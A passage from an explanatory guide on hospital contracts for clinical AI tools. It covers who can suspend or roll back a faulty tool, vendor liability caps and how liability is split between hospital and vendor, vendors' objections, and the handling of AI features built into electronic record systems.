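The Health Sector Coordinating Council's chart of responsibilities assigns drift monitoring to the tool's "business owner", the manager whose department uses it. If the tool has to be rolled back to an earlier version, the hospital's IT team and the vendor do the work, and the chief information officer and the business owner are accountable. Clinical leaders only have to be consulted. This arrangement may be reasonable for a planned rollback, but it is too slow if a tool starts giving wrong drug doses at 3 a.m.

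A better rule lets the senior clinician on duty switch the tool off at once, but requires evidence and a second person's approval to switch it on again. The contract should state that a suspension in good faith isn't a breach. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends rights to pause, restrict or disable a tool and, where feasible, to return to an earlier version. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests setting warning and stop limits in advance so that staff don't have to debate them during an emergency.

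Switching the tool off can be risky, because nurses may have stopped doing the checks it replaced. The guide therefore calls for a plan to keep care going at each stage of a gradual shutdown, from limiting the tool's use to turning it off completely. For a sepsis alert, an early stage could be turning it off only on the ward where it performs poorly.

Before a tool can return after a serious incident, Appendix E requires the vendor to explain the cause, prove that it has patched any weakness and have its security chief certify the system. These requirements cover security thoroughly, but they don't include a new accuracy test, which would matter more if the incident was a run of missed diagnoses.

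Under the sample terms, a hospital can end the contract with 90 days' notice, or 30 days after warning the vendor of a breach if the vendor hasn't corrected it. The hospital can suspend the tool in the meantime to protect patients. The vendor must return the hospital's data and provide up to 40 hours of help with the move. The hospital should also ask for the tool's past scores, so it can compare the next tool with this one.

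### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

Most online software contracts cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why*. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a tool, and a patient wins $2 million from the hospital because the model was faulty. Under that cap, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor accepted all the blame.

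The notes in Appendix E warn against inappropriately capping damages for patient harm, but the sample wording still caps them when an ordinary fault injures a patient. It lifts the cap for data breaches, copyright and patent claims, gross negligence and privacy violations. The checklist recommends caps that reflect clinical risk, and Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) suggests considering an exception for patient-safety events. It also advises hospitals to require insurance, since a small company may be unable to pay what it has promised.

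Morgan Lewis would divide liability by cause, such as faults in the model's design, faulty connections to the record system, poor data from the hospital, misuse, and the vendor's failure to send updates or warnings. Distribution shift doesn't fit neatly under any of these, because a model can work as designed, on correct data, and still miss cases because the patients have changed. The contract could make the vendor responsible for harm within the test conditions it disclosed, and the hospital responsible if it used the tool outside those conditions after a clear warning.

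Vendors often exclude outputs from a model that the hospital has customised, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. That is a serious gap for a tool like version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. The contract should state that setting a threshold, or retraining by the vendor's own method, doesn't cancel the vendor's duties. A draft federal bill from March 2026 raises a similar problem because it would let courts treat an organisation that "substantially modifies" an AI system as its developer, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*.

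These terms divide costs between the hospital and the vendor, but patients can still sue either of them. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) expect patients to struggle with such claims until the law adapts, and consider careful negotiation an important way for hospitals to reduce their risk. The American Medical Association's position, which is not law, is that doctors, developers and healthcare organisations each have their own responsibilities, and that nobody should expect doctors to protect patients from harm by AI when so much is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

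### Vendors' objections

The contract should keep the vendor's warranty but divide the duties, because vendors don't control a hospital's data or working practice. The vendor can answer for the software and its documentation, and the hospital for its data, staff and equipment. A company shouldn't have to refund its fee because nurses ignored correct alerts, for example. But a vendor that inspected the hospital's data feed before signing has less excuse to blame the feed later.

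The objection that retesting slows improvements also has some merit. In Codlin and colleagues' study, the update raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.72 among older men who had had tuberculosis before, so a clinic that refused it would have missed that benefit. The amount of testing can depend on the change. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a tool whose developer had its accuracy fully retested after changes to the model's architecture, but not after corrections to coding errors. The hospital can check which kind of change it is, without relying on the vendor, by running the stored cases through both versions. If every score is the same, a quick check of the live connection is enough. If the scores differ, the hospital can follow the advice in *Beyond overall accuracy* and run the new version silently beside the old one, adjust the threshold,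 and have a rollback plan ready.

Bargaining power is a harder problem. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* tells healthcare buyers to "take advantage of the buyer's market", but judging by the TermScout figures, buyers don't seem to have the advantage. The consultancy Clearwater says vendors resist most on liability caps, indemnities, insurance and intellectual property. A small hospital might do better to concentrate on terms an honest vendor can easily meet, such as notice of updates, copies of all scores and the right to stop using the tool. These terms would also do more to prevent harm than a higher liability cap.

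Small hospitals can also buy together. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, has approved nine vendors of note-drafting tools through a competitive process, so each clinic doesn't have to vet them alone. But *A framework for analysing learning health systems* notes that hospitals often aren't parties to centrally negotiated contracts for their information systems and can't shape the terms. A group contract should therefore let each member run its own acceptance test, suspend the tool and enforce the warranty itself.

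These terms are all hard to apply to a risk score built into the record software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that record systems have switched on AI features without any AI review by the hospital. There may be no tender and no separate fee to withhold, and a liability cap based on the fees for that feature could be zero.

The hospital has its best chance to change this when it renews the main record contract. It can require every new predictive feature to arrive switched off, with its test conditions attached, and to stay off until the hospital has tested it. The contract can also base the liability cap on the fees for the whole record system. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still leave a new feature off, but only if someone has read the release notes and knows the feature is there.
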